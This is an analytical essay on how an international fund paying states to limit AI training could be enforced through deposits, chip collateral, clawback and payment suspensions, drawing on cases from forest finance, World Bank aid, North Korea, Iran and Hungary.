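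The greater danger is that the state joins and then violates the limit. Suppose the payers think a violation is worth $15 billion to the state, but it is worth $25 billion. With a $10 billion deposit, violating is worth $110 billion on average, complying $100 billion and staying out $80 billion, so the state will pay the deposit and then violate the limit. Deterring the violation would take a $30 billion deposit. A government that values a breakout at $500 billion would pay almost any deposit the payers could plausibly demand, so willingness to pay is weak evidence of good faith.

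A state that is willing to comply may still refuse to post a deposit because it distrusts the payers. Suppose a state thinks each payment has an 85% chance of arriving. Discounting at 10% a year, it expects to gain about $3 billion by joining without a deposit. If it must also deposit $10 billion, which it thinks it has an 85% chance of getting back, the deposit costs it about $5 billion, and it stays out.

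Payers could reassure a state by putting their own money into escrow before it pays the deposit. Poorer states may also be unable to raise $10 billion for the deposit. The payers could lend them the money, but a state willing to violate the agreement might also default on the loan. It is probably better to build up these states' deposits from the payments they earn.

### Computing hardware as collateral

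A recipient could also pledge its chips as collateral. The most ambitious version of this idea is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and in it the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Each country could destroy the other's computing power, but only if it was willing to lose its own in return, so the data centres in effect serve as collateral. Supporters and critics call this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

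Hostages of this kind could matter for the two countries that cash is least likely to restrain. With a 50% chance of detection, deterring a violation worth $500 billion takes a stake of $1 trillion, which no fund is likely to provide. The 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI counted would have cost about $630 billion at the price of an H100. One country's chips would cost less than that, but an economy that relied on AI could lose far more than their purchase price if they stopped working.

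However, destroying the chips is a much cruder penalty than taking a deposit. A payer loses nothing when a violator forfeits $10 billion, but a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would also lose its own. The rival would know that the country might never do this over a single illegal training run.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the plan has almost no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way to make AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until both agree to a ban. The critic doubts that either government would put its economy at the other's mercy on those terms.

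One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author thought mutual vulnerability combined with open research would still be a significant improvement on the present situation, even if governments had to handle disputes case by case. That may be true, but it does not answer the critic's point about getting governments to sign. An obvious addition would be a rule that a verifier must certify a violation before anyone can act, although the two countries would still have to agree on the verifier.

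The critic adds that a government could use the same power for other purposes. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying both countries' chips even if neither had broken the agreement. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous, so each side would have more reason to suspect the other's motives than they would with missiles. A cash deposit with a third party is safer in this respect because neither side acting alone can cause it to be lost.

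Hardware also becomes less effective as collateral if training becomes much more efficient. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked how a deal would remain stable if both governments knew of an algorithm so efficient that each could secretly run superintelligence. A government in that position might not care what happened to its declared data centres. The plan tries to slow research on algorithms partly for this reason.

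A one-sided arrangement seems more practical for a smaller recipient, which could move its chips to a monitored data centre in a neutral country, use them remotely for permitted work and lose them if the verifier found a violation. But the chips would not be worth much as collateral. Ten thousand H100s cost about $310 million at 2025 prices, 3% of the $10 billion deposit in the example, and older chips lose value as better ones appear.

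Moving the chips abroad would help more by making it harder for the state to resume training. If this cut the resumption value by $1 billion a year, as a partial chip embargo might, it would add as much to the stake as the cash deposit. The state would have to trust the host country not to read its data or seize the chips, which may be difficult for any government that uses the chips for military or intelligence work.

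## Clawback after a violation

Under clawback, the recipient gets its compensation on time and can spend it, but must repay some or all of it if the verifier later finds a violation. This should appeal to a state that distrusts foreign parliaments and banks, because nobody else holds its money, but it shifts the risk to the payers, who may not be repaid.

The payers can bill the recipient or subtract the debt from later payments. If they paid in goods, such as chips, they can ask for the goods back.

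Billing the state for past payments after a violation adds little to deterrence. Suppose the payers in the running example gave the state $10 billion last year, ten years of payments remain, and the contract lets the payers reclaim last year's money after a violation. The future payments already put $20 billion at stake. If the payers have an even chance of recovering the $10 billion, the claim adds $5 billion, raising the stake to $25 billion. At 50% detection, the state's expected loss is $12.5 billion, still less than the $15 billion it would gain from the violation. If the payers had held back last year's money instead, it would have added the full $10 billion to the stake.

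### Why a state might not repay

A court can order a company to repay a debt and seize its property if it refuses. But under sovereign immunity, a rule of international law, one country's courts generally cannot seize another country's public property. Embassies, warships and central bank reserves have especially strong protection. A state can waive its immunity in the contract, but a waiver helps only if the state owns property abroad that a court can seize.

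A waiver of immunity may do little to help creditors collect from a state. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, the hedge fund NML Capital won court judgments on bonds whose terms waived immunity. In 2012 it persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy training ship, but an international tribunal ordered the ship's release about ten weeks later. Blocking Argentina's new payments worked much better than trying to seize its property. The fund got its money only in 2016, after an American judge had barred Argentina from paying its other bondholders unless it also paid holdouts such as NML.

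The government may also have spent the money. A successor would then have to borrow or raise taxes to pay for its predecessor's violation.

A violator has little reason to repay voluntarily, but the payers could refuse to resume payments until it does. With ten years left, the state would be $20 billion better off inside the agreement than training openly, so it would repay $10 billion to get back in. The violation would then cost it only $10 billion, whereas ending the deal would cost it $20 billion. If the payers can enforce a claim only by threatening to withhold future payments, they cannot recover more than those payments are worth to the state. Clawback increases what the state stands to lose only if the payers have another means of enforcement, such as seizing its property abroad, withholding other aid or restricting its access to credit.

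Subtracting the debt from later payments is easier, because the payers don't need a court. But if they subtract more than $2 billion a year, the state in the example will do better by leaving and training openly. They can therefore recover at most $20 billion over ten years, or $4 billion if only two years are left.

### Refunding every past payment

The US Conservation Reserve Program pays farmers to take environmentally sensitive land out of production, usually for 10 to 15 years. If a farmer breaks the contract, the government can end it for all or part of the land. The farmer then loses all future payments for that land, refunds every past payment for it with interest, and pays damages set by the contract, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 7. Agriculture § 7.1410.52 Violations*. Suppose a farmer has received $100 an acre each year for six years on 50 acres and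 then ploughs up 10 of them. The farmer would owe $6,000 if the government ended the contract for those 10 acres and $30,000 if it ended the whole contract, plus interest and damages in either case.

A similar rule in an AI agreement would put more past payments at risk each year, while the amount at stake in future payments shrinks. The table shows how likely recovery would have to be for the total stake to reach the $30 billion needed for deterrence, ignoring interest and damages.

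| Years left | Stake from future payments ($ billion) | Money already paid ($ billion) | Chance of recovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 | 10 | Not enough even if certain |
| 7 | 14 | 30 | 53% |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 40% |
| 2 | 4 | 80 | 33% |

A claim on all past payments would in theory be most useful in the last years, when the payers would otherwise have to hold back very large sums. But they are much less likely to recover $80 billion than $10 billion. A farmer who owes a refund cannot move the land abroad and is subject to the courts of the government that wants the money back, whereas a state can move assets out of the payers' reach and is not subject to their courts.

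A false finding halfway through the agreement would leave a compliant state owing $50 billion. At the error rate used earlier, a compliant state has a 55% chance of at least one false finding in ten years. Few states would sign unless a refund required much stronger proof than a delayed payment does. An older version of the American rule let officials reduce a refund if leniency would not undermine the programme. That discretion helps honest farmers but also lets a violator bargain over the size of the refund.

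### Deductions for lost forest

In November 2025, Brazil launched the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, which is designed to deduct penalties by formula. The facility would invest money from governments and private investors and use part of the profit to pay tropical countries $4 a year for each hectare of standing forest. If a country clears less than 0.3% of its forest in a year, each cleared hectare reduces its payment by $400, the payment for 100 hectares. If it clears between 0.3% and 0.5%, the deduction doubles. A hectare degraded by fire counts as 35 lost hectares. These rates come from Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *COP30 Brazil launches Tropical Forests Forever Facility to compensate countries for conservation*. For the first three years, the facility would ignore other degradation, such as logging damage, because it is hard to monitor, according to Plant-for-the-Planet's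 *Tropical Forest Forever Facility Concept Note 3*.

A country with 10 million hectares of forest would start with a $40 million payment. Clearing 20,000 hectares (0.2%) would cost it $8 million, and clearing 40,000 would cost it $32 million. At 50,000 hectares it would lose the whole payment, and clearing more would cost it nothing further that year.

In *Improving Tropical Forest Financing*, Harstad (2025) calls it a severe flaw that the payment cannot fall below zero, because it then has no effect on a government that wants to clear a lot of forest. An AI fund would have the same problem if a single violation could use up a year's payment. The fund could carry the rest of the penalty forward as a debt, but if the debt grew too large, the state would rather leave.

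The incentive is substantial for a country that stays below the cut-off. Mongabay's *Brazil launches fund tying forest cash to steep deforestation penalties* (2025) reports that clearing in Brazil fell by more than 628,000 hectares, to 671,200 in 2024. A fall of that size would be worth about $250 million at $400 a hectare. But the facility pays its investors first, and if its profits are too low, it reduces the payment per hectare. The penalties would shrink too, so a bad year in the financial markets would make deforestation cheaper. An AI fund's deterrent should not depend on investment returns.

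These deductions are untested, because the facility had made no forest payments by October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Canada Commits Up to C$560 Million to Tropical Forest Facility* (2026). TFFF (2026) announced that the interim board had adopted a charter in July but still had to write an operations manual and set up the investment fund. Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026) reports that by mid-November the facility had raised $7.8 billion of the $10 billion it wanted from governments and philanthropies in 2026, and that Brazil had cut the fund's overall initial target from $125 billion to $50 billion. Canada then promised up to about $390 million. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) counted only two newly announced contributions at that month's climate summit.

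The contributors have also made their money conditional on one another's. Norway will lend up to $3 billion only if the facility reaches $10 billion by the end of the year, and Indonesia will invest $1 billion once Brazil has made its own contribution. The payers in an AI agreement might also wait for one another, and a recipient would be unwise to stop training before the funding was secured.

### Payments as loans

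Harstad would replace the grants with loans that a country has to repay, with high interest, only if its deforestation exceeds a threshold. A later government that wanted to clear the forest would inherit the debt, which suits a current government that wants the forest to survive. He estimates that a given sum could protect three to five times as much forest this way.

A country could still default. Harstad suggests making the loans senior, so the borrower must repay them before its other debts. The country then could not default on the forest loan while still paying its other lenders. But private lenders might lend less to a country with such a debt, which would reduce the savings.

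If such a loan raised the chance of recovering last year's $10 billion from 50% to 90%, the stake in the example would rise from $25 billion to $29 billion, almost enough for deterrence. That makes it a better clawback than a simple bill. But Harstad's savings probably would not apply here, because they depend partly on the present government's wish to restrain its successors. A government that signs an AI agreement may be planning the violation itself, and would willingly leave the debt to its successor.

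States already issue debt with conditions like these on a small scale. In 2022 Uruguay sold 12-year bonds at 5.75% interest. The rate falls by 0.15 percentage points for success on each of two environmental targets and rises by the same amount for failure. On $1 billion of debt, missing one target would cost $1.5 million a year. The bonds show that a government will accept such terms when little is at stake, but Harstad wants much larger rewards and penalties.

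### Asking for goods back

A country must sign a cooperation agreement with the United States before it can import American reactors, their critical parts or reactor fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026). If a country without nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United States may demand the return of what it supplied, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance*. It may also demand weapons-usable material that the country has made with American equipment.

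The United States does not appear to have ever used this right. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, shows why using it would be difficult. India made the plutonium for the test in a research reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but India kept the reactor and ran it until 2010. Congress added the right of return to American law four years after the test, but the right would not have made it easier to remove a radioactive reactor against its owner's wishes. The right may still discourage violations, since it gives the United States a legal basis for ending supplies and demanding compensation.

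Chips are easier to ship back than reactors, but a state that has broken a training limit would want to keep them, and returning them would not remove the models it had already trained. Payers who want to offer computing power as compensation should keep the chips in their own data centres and give the recipient remote access, which they can end without having to recover anything.

The law, as published by GovInfo, does not require a right of return in agreements with states that already have nuclear weapons. The strongest states in an AI agreement would probably also refuse clawback.

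### China and CFC-11

The hardest test of clawback so far involved CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas once common in insulating foam. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund had promised China about $150 million to shut down its CFC production. China reported that it had stopped.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although no country admitted making the gas. Measurements at remote stations had shown that its atmospheric concentration was falling more slowly than it should. The Environmental Investigation Agency then exposed what it describes as massive illegal use of the gas by Chinese foam manufacturers (EIA, 2021). Measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced around half or more of the increase to eastern China.

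The Fund responded by examining how China monitored and enforced its ban. Its executive committee discussed the emissions at length at its 83rd meeting and considered how to strengthen its own reporting rules, according to a statement from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The Fund does not appear to have asked for any of its earlier payments back. Asking would have been awkward, because private firms had broken Chinese law and it was hard to tell what share of the payments had been wasted. Even a full refund of $150 million would have been trivial for China's government.

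The emissions fell after China cracked down on the producers. By 2021 the concentration of the gas was falling again, though EIA noted that scientists still did not know the exact scale of the illegal emissions. Exposure and ordinary enforcement seem to have solved most of the problem without a financial penalty.

An AI fund could not count on this. CFC-11 spreads around the world, so any country can measure it, but an illegal training run leaves no such trace. China's government could also stop the emissions without giving up anything it wanted, because the profits were going to small manufacturers. A government running its own secret AI programme would have to be willing to police itself.

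The case does support a long period for recovery. The illegal emissions went on for about five years before scientists reported them, and by then payers who held back only one year's money would have released the rest. If a hidden site has a 20% chance of being discovered each year, as assumed earlier, a right to reclaim payments for ten years would cover 89% of violations, though payers might not recover the money. The contract should also make the state liable for what its companies do, because otherwise a government could keep the money by avoiding finding out about their violations.

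### Would paying first make a state more careful?

Clawback might deter violations more than these sums suggest if governments, like many people, dislike losing money more than they like gaining it. Psychologists call this loss aversion, and employers can use it by awarding a bonus first and taking it back if results are poor.

In *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory*, Hossain and List (2012) told some workers at a Chinese electronics manufacturer that they would earn a bonus for meeting a production target, and told others that they had provisionally received the bonus but would lose it if they missed the target. Both offers raised output. Among teams, the threat of losing the bonus raised it by about 1% more than the promise of earning it.

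*Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing* (Fryer, Levitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment near Chicago in which some teachers received a payment at the start of the school year and had to return money if their pupils did not improve enough. Other teachers could earn a bonus at the end of the year. Over the two waves, paying first raised mathematics scores by a modest 0.12 standard deviations. The end-of-year bonus raised them by 0.05, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But all of the benefit from paying first came from the first wave.

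There is little reason to expect a government to dislike repaying a dollar twice as much as missing out on one. If it did, an even chance of having to repay $10 billion would count as $10 billion instead of $5 billion, and the stake in the example would reach the necessary $30 billion. The teachers had the money in their own bank accounts, but the officials who decide whether to start a secret training programme would not be repaying anything themselves, and might have left office before repayment was due. The teachers also worked for schools that could find them, and they expected to be paid again. A government that doubts anyone can make it repay may treat the money as its own.

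## Suspending payments as a penalty

Even if payers cannot recover money already paid to a violator, they can suspend future payments until it complies again. The agreement stays in force during a suspension, whereas termination would release both sides from their obligations.

Suspension also differs from withholding one instalment over unmet conditions. When Ukraine was late with some reforms, the EU held back part of one instalment, but nobody accused Ukraine of breaking the deal and later instalments went ahead. Under some other agreements, a violation automatically brings back old sanctions. That places a new burden on the violator, while suspension only takes away a benefit.

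The main difficulty with suspension is that a state paid to limit its AI training has less reason to do so when the money stops, and may think it no longer has to. International law partly supports that view. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can suspend a treaty after a serious breach, but this normally releases both sides from their obligations to each other until the suspension ends. An AI agreement should therefore explicitly allow payers to suspend payments without suspending the training limit.

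### How long a state would wait

A clause like that needs an incentive behind it. The state in the running example receives $10 billion a year and could earn $8 billion a year by training openly. Suppose the verifier finds a violation with ten years left, and the payers suspend payments for two years. If the state keeps to the limit while it waits, it will collect $80 billion over the remaining eight years. It would earn the same by leaving and training openly for all ten years. With any longer suspension, the state would earn more by leaving.

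| Resumption value ($ billion a year) | Longest suspension the state would sit out, ten years left | Longest suspension, five years left |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 years | 1 year |
| 7 | 3 years | 18 months |
| 5 | 5 years | 2 years 6 months |

A two-year suspension costs the state $20 billion, as much as ending the agreement would, but is better for the payers, who get two years of restraint without paying and keep the agreement. If a partial chip embargo cut the resumption value to $7 billion, the payers could suspend payments for three years. The state would then lose $30 billion, enough to deter the $15 billion violation when the chance of detection is 50%.

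These figures ignore discounting, which makes states less willing to wait because the unpaid years come first. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the state in the top row would wait a little under a year and a half.

### Why payers might keep paying

The payers may not want to suspend payments. Suppose they value the state's full restraint at $14 billion a year, and a small secret programme reduces that value to $12 billion. Paying $10 billion for the remaining restraint still benefits them. If they expect a suspension to push the state into training openly, they will probably keep paying.

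If the state thinks beforehand that the payers have only an even chance of acting on a finding of a violation, a 50% chance of detection becomes a 25% chance of losing the money. The payers would then have to offer $14 billion a year, instead of $11 billion, to deter the same violation.

World Bank lending provides the best evidence on how often lenders carry out such threats. From the 1980s the Bank made "structural adjustment" loans, which it paid in instalments on condition that governments reformed their economies. *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done* (Svensson, 2003) used data from about 200 of these programmes and found that the share of the promised money that governments received on schedule was unrelated to whether they had carried out the reforms.

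In *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, Svensson (2006) blames the way donors budget. They first commit money to a country and only later decide whether to release it. By then, staff usually cannot spend it anywhere else, and an unspent budget may mean a smaller one next year. Many country departments at Sweden's aid agency paid out as much as 40% of their annual money in the last two months of the budget year. Only 2% of the staff interviewed there said promotions depended on how well past projects had performed.

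Politics also mattered. In *The political economy of conditionality*, Kilby (2009) used data on 97 countries from 1984 to 2005 to test whether the Bank was more lenient towards friends of the United States, its most influential member. Kilby counted a country as a friend if it sided with the United States more on the UN votes that the US government considered important than on UN votes in general.

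Among countries that were not friends of the United States, a rise of 20 percentage points in inflation went with a fall of about $16 million in the World Bank's annual payments, or 13% of a typical year's total. Among friends, higher inflation made no detectable difference. Friends accounted for 87% of the observations, so the Bank seems to have penalised higher inflation in only a small minority of cases. Kilby could not see the terms of individual loans and used inflation and exchange rates as stand-ins for compliance. But the pattern did not appear when countries had only project loans, which depend much less on economic policy, and this makes favouritism a more convincing explanation.

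An AI fund would be under similar pressure if its payers had allies among the recipients. A rival that saw a payer's ally go unpunished for hiding a data centre would have good reason to doubt the rules.

Weak enforcement also lets a government collect money repeatedly for the same promise. According to Collier (2001), in *Consensus Building, Knowledge, and Conditionality*, the World Bank paid Kenya on five separate occasions, over a decade and a half, for a single reform of its farm policy. Collier, then a research director at the Bank, argues that a government that does not want a reform has little reason to maintain it once the money has arrived. One African head of state threatened to undo reforms unless donors stopped complaining about political rights in his or her country. An AI fund could likewise end up paying several times to close the same data centre.

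Lenders have recently been firmer with Kenya. Mwanaspoti's *IMF, World Bank play hardball with Kenya* reports that the International Monetary Fund ended a loan programme in March 2025 and withheld about $851 million after Kenya missed conditions. The World Bank froze a separate loan until Kenya passed laws on conflicts of interest and social protection. Parliament passed both, but the bank's new conditions then held up the money again, according to Mwanaspoti's *World Bank’s new conditions freeze Sh96.9bn Kenya loan*. Suspending payments can evidently secure a single, visible act such as a vote in parliament, but a training limit requires continuing restraint, which is more like the farm policy that Kenya kept reversing.

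### Giving the money to other recipients

Svensson's remedy is to promise a sum to a group of countries and divide it according to how well each performs. Donors then always have another use for the money, so withholding it from one country no longer leaves them with an unspent budget.

An AI fund should pay every state that complies, so it would not need to rank recipients, but it could share forfeited money among them. If ten states each received $10 billion a year, suspending one state's payments for a year would give each of the other nine about $1.1 billion more. Payers would then save nothing by accusing a state of violations, and the other recipients would want the fund to enforce its rules.

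Svensson considers several objections, including that recipients might collude and that aid agency managers might resist losing discretion. In an AI agreement, recipients could also profit from falsely accusing one another, so they should not help choose the inspectors.

The remedy would also achieve less for AI than for aid. Aid money can reduce more poverty if it moves to a better-run country. But moving compensation to nine states that already keep to a training limit would not make up for a tenth that breaks it, so the payers may still prefer to pay the tenth state for whatever restraint it offers.

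### North Korea's fuel

In October 1994 North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme, which included one working reactor, two larger ones under construction and a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. In return, the United States would arrange to supply two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. International inspectors monitored the freeze.

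An international consortium delivered the oil, often late because the US Congress was slow to approve the money. The power reactors fell years behind schedule, and builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002. North Korea kept its plutonium plants frozen throughout these delays.

In October 2002 American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another way to make material for bombs. North Korea denied having admitted it. On 14 November the consortium said it would suspend oil deliveries from December and that future shipments would depend on North Korea dismantling the uranium programme.

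North Korea announced on 12 December that it would restart its reactor. It removed the inspectors' seals and cameras, and the inspectors had left by the end of the month. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and soon afterwards it restarted the reactor. It also extracted enough plutonium for roughly half a dozen bombs from about 8,000 used fuel rods stored under the freeze. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

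One view is that the suspension failed badly, because the United States and its partners saved some fuel oil but lost an eight-year freeze on the programme closest to producing a bomb.

Others argue that North Korea had already broken the deal and that the suspension merely made this public. North Korea had been acquiring enrichment technology from Pakistan while it received the oil, and the Agreed Framework committed it to take steps to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment. On this view, more oil would have subsidised a second route to the bomb.

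The evidence partly supports both views. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. But in 2007 a US intelligence official had told the Senate that the agencies were only moderately confident that the enrichment programme was continuing. The violation was probably real, but stopping all the oil looks like a poor response. The consortium demanded an end to a programme that North Korea denied having and nobody could inspect, so North Korea had no obvious way to get the suspension lifted. Cutting some of the oil until inspectors had visited a suspected site might have preserved the freeze, although a government determined to have bombs might have expelled the inspectors anyway.

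An AI fund could face the same choice. Suppose the verifier finds 1,000 hidden chips in a state that has 100,000 more in monitored data centres. If suspending all payments led the state to expel the inspectors, those 100,000 chips could go unmonitored, a hundred times as many as were hidden.

### Iran after the American withdrawal

Benefits can also stop when nobody has found a violation. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it, in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions.

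Britain, France and Germany wanted Iran to keep receiving the economic benefits, but their companies feared American penalties. A European trade channel completed only one transaction before it closed in 2023. A fund for AI restraint could be just as vulnerable to the loss of one large payer. If a payer that provided 40% of the money withdrew, the payment in the example would fall from $10 billion to $6 billion a year. The state would then do better by training openly, even if every other payer kept paying.

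Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then abandoned them in steps, at first about 60 days apart. It exceeded the limits on its uranium stock and on enrichment in July 2019, resumed enrichment at an underground site that November, and dropped the limits on centrifuges in January 2020. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. It cited a clause in the deal under which it would treat new sanctions as grounds to stop meeting some or all of its commitments.

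Iran, as the recipient, in effect responded by suspending its own compliance in stages. It said it would reverse the steps if the benefits returned, and it could have diluted or exported the uranium. But it could not undo what its engineers had learned from running more advanced centrifuges. An illegally trained AI model would be even harder to take back. A recipient that wanted to respond gradually could start by restricting inspectors' visits, which would at least leave time to negotiate.

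In case Iran violated the deal, the UN Security Council resolution endorsing it let any participant report serious non-performance. The council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the UN sanctions lifted, or they would return. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions, but vetoing this resolution would have brought the old ones back.

Britain, France and Germany used this procedure, known as snapback, on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. This was six years after Iran first exceeded the limits and three months after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The European governments had delayed partly because snapback would destroy what was left of the deal. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

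Snapback solved the problem of the veto, but a state still had to decide to use it, and others had to enforce the result. A smaller penalty might have been easier to use earlier. The rules also need to specify who may start the process. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, most of the council objected that the US had already left the deal.

### Brazil and Hungary

Brazil set up the Amazon Fund in 2008 to receive donations as a reward for reducing deforestation. Norway supplied more than 90% of the money. In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro's government abolished the committees that ran the fund, and Norway suspended a payment of about $33 million. More than $500 million already donated sat unused.

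The suspension had little visible effect on the forest. Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon rose from about 7,500 square kilometres in the year to July 2018 to about 13,000 in the year to July 2021. Bolsonaro's successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, revived the fund when he took office in January 2023, and donors resumed their payments. By the year to July 2025, clearing had fallen to about 5,800 square kilometres. Lula's government also enforced forest law much more strictly, which probably explains more of the fall than the donors' money.

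More money was at stake in the European Union's dispute with Hungary over corruption and the rule of law. In December 2022 the member states froze about €6.3 billion, or 55% of the money committed to three regional development programmes (Xinhua, *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary*, 2026). The EU also withheld other money under separate rules. By May 2026 the total known to be blocked was €17.6 billion (Racz, *€16.4bn of EU funds to Hungary now conditionally unblocked*, 2026), roughly 8% of Hungary's annual economic output.

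Viktor Orbán's government made some reforms, but not enough to get all the money released. Péter Magyar campaigned on a promise to unlock it and won the April 2026 election by a landslide, according to Euronews' *Hungary says it has met all conditions* (2026). The new government said it had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, and in October the member states released €4.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). Hungary had permanently lost the other €2.1 billion because the suspended commitments expired after two years under EU budget rules.

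A further €10 billion from the EU's pandemic recovery fund depended on 27 "super-milestones", such as joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office (Euronews, 2026). Hungary said it had met all the conditions by the 31 August deadline. On 20 November the Commission cleared only part of the payment (Euronews, *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law*, 2026). The EU was evidently still checking the conditions, even though it liked this Hungarian government much better than the previous one.

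The Commission had been less strict in December 2023, when it authorised the release of about €10.2 billion to Orbán's government, according to eucrim's *Spotlight AG*. It did so just before an EU summit, and Orbán then dropped his veto on opening membership talks with Ukraine. Daniel Freund, a member of the European Parliament, writes in *EU Advocate General* (2026) that the Parliament suspects a connection.

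The Parliament challenged the release in court. In February 2026, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the EU's top court, recommended that the court annul it. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026), she argued that the Commission could not pay until the required reforms were in force and working in practice, and that it had to show Hungary had met each condition. Her opinion does not bind the court. An AI agreement could include the same two rules, which would make it harder for payers to trade a finding of compliance for a favour on something else.

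In both Hungary and Brazil, full cooperation resumed only after voters replaced the government, although suspending payments looks like a success in Hungary and a failure in the case of Brazil's Amazon Fund. The suspension probably mattered more in Hungary, because the sum was large enough to become an election issue and the next government could still recover most of it.

Waiting for an election would be far too slow for an AI agreement. The first suspension of Hungary's money lasted almost four years. In that time, a hidden site with 1,000 H100 chips could complete more than 100 prohibited training runs. Some recipients might also not hold competitive elections.

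### Terms for an AI agreement

The fund should be able to make small cuts as well as stop payments completely. A deduction of a few hundred million dollars for a late chip register would be well below the $2 billion a year at which the state in the example might leave. If the state refused to admit inspectors, the fund could stop all payments until it let them in. After a confirmed prohibited run, the fund could suspend payments for a year and add more time for each further run, so that the state still has a reason to stop.

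A cure period gives a state time to correct a breach before the penalty takes effect. Thirty days might be enough to register missing chips. A state cannot undo a prohibited training run, so after one it should have to serve the suspension and take steps that the verifier can certify, such as moving the hidden chips to a monitored site. The fund should avoid demands that no inspector can check, like the oil consortium's 2002 demand that North Korea dismantle a uranium programme.

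The agreement must also specify what happens to the payments missed during a suspension. The state should receive them with interest if the finding of a violation was wrong, and lose them if it was right. Paying them after a real violation would reduce the penalty to a delay, and a one-year delay of $10 billion would cost a state with a 10% discount rate only about $0.9 billion.

The duty to keep to the training limit during a suspension will be more credible if the state would lose money by breaking it. Suppose the payers already owe the state $10 billion for past compliance, and the state will forfeit that money if it trains above the limit during the suspension. With ten years left, it would then accept three years without pay instead of two. That raises the penalty from $20 billion to $30 billion, enough to deter the violation in the example. Inspectors would need full access throughout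 the suspension, and the fund should keep paying for their work.

A recipient should not vote on its own suspension, but removing that vote may not be enough if the recipient can still block other decisions. Hungary could not veto the 2022 freeze on its EU funds, but it could veto aid to Ukraine and a minimum corporate tax. The Commission had proposed freezing 65% of the money, and the member states settled on 55% as part of a deal in which Hungary dropped those vetoes.

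An AI fund could require a vote to stop a suspension rather than to impose one, as the Security Council did for sanctions on Iran. Once the verifier certified a violation, payments would go into a holding account unless a large majority of the governing council voted within 30 days to continue them. Payments should likewise resume once the verifier certifies that the state has corrected the violation, unless a large majority objects, so that payers could not prolong a suspension simply to save money. An independent panel should still confirm the violation before the state permanently loses anything.

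## Threatening to resume training for a higher payment

Suspension, clawback and forfeited deposits punish a state that has violated the training limit. A state that has complied can also threaten to train openly above the limit unless the payers pay it more. In the running example, the state receives $10 billion a year and could earn $8 billion a year by training openly. Suppose its restraint is worth $20 billion a year to the payers, and it now asks for $14 billion.

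The worry that a compensation fund invites such demands depends on four premises:

1. The recipient is able to resume training.
2. The payers value its restraint at more than they pay for it.
3. The recipient would carry out the threat if they refused.
4. The payers would rather pay more than lose the restraint.

If all four held without limit, the state could push the price to just under $20 billion, and the payers would gain almost nothing from the agreement.

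### Would the threat work?

Whether a state can resume training depends mainly on its chips. If a recipient cannot buy new chips, its threat is strongest in the early years because, as MIRI points out, chips break down with use and become obsolete with age. More efficient training methods counteract this by letting old chips do more. A recipient that makes its own chips can keep the ability to resume for as long as it likes.

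The payers presumably value the recipient's restraint at more than the price, or they would not have signed. But the recipient does not know how much more. If its restraint were worth only $13 billion a year to the payers, a demand for $14 billion would end the agreement and leave the recipient $2 billion a year worse off.

The same $2 billion makes it doubtful that the state would carry out its threat permanently. A short demonstration would cost much less. If the state trained openly for three months, it would miss a $2.5 billion payment and earn $2 billion, for a net loss of $0.5 billion. A rise to $14 billion a year would bring it an extra $40 billion over ten years. If the payers would otherwise resume payments at the old rate, the demonstration is worthwhile as long as the chance that they agree to the rise is better than one in 80.

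Money withheld to deter secret violations also deters open threats if the state would forfeit it by training openly. If the payers are holding $10 billion that the state has earned, for example, the demonstration costs the state $10.5 billion, and it needs a better than one-in-four chance of success to expect a gain.

Giving in looks sensible for the payers when they face a single recipient. They still gain $6 billion a year after paying $14 billion, and they gain nothing if they refuse and the state leaves. With ten such recipients, refusing makes more financial sense. Losing one state would cost the payers the $10 billion a year they now gain from its restraint, while giving in would cost them an extra $40 billion a year if the other nine demanded and got the same increase.

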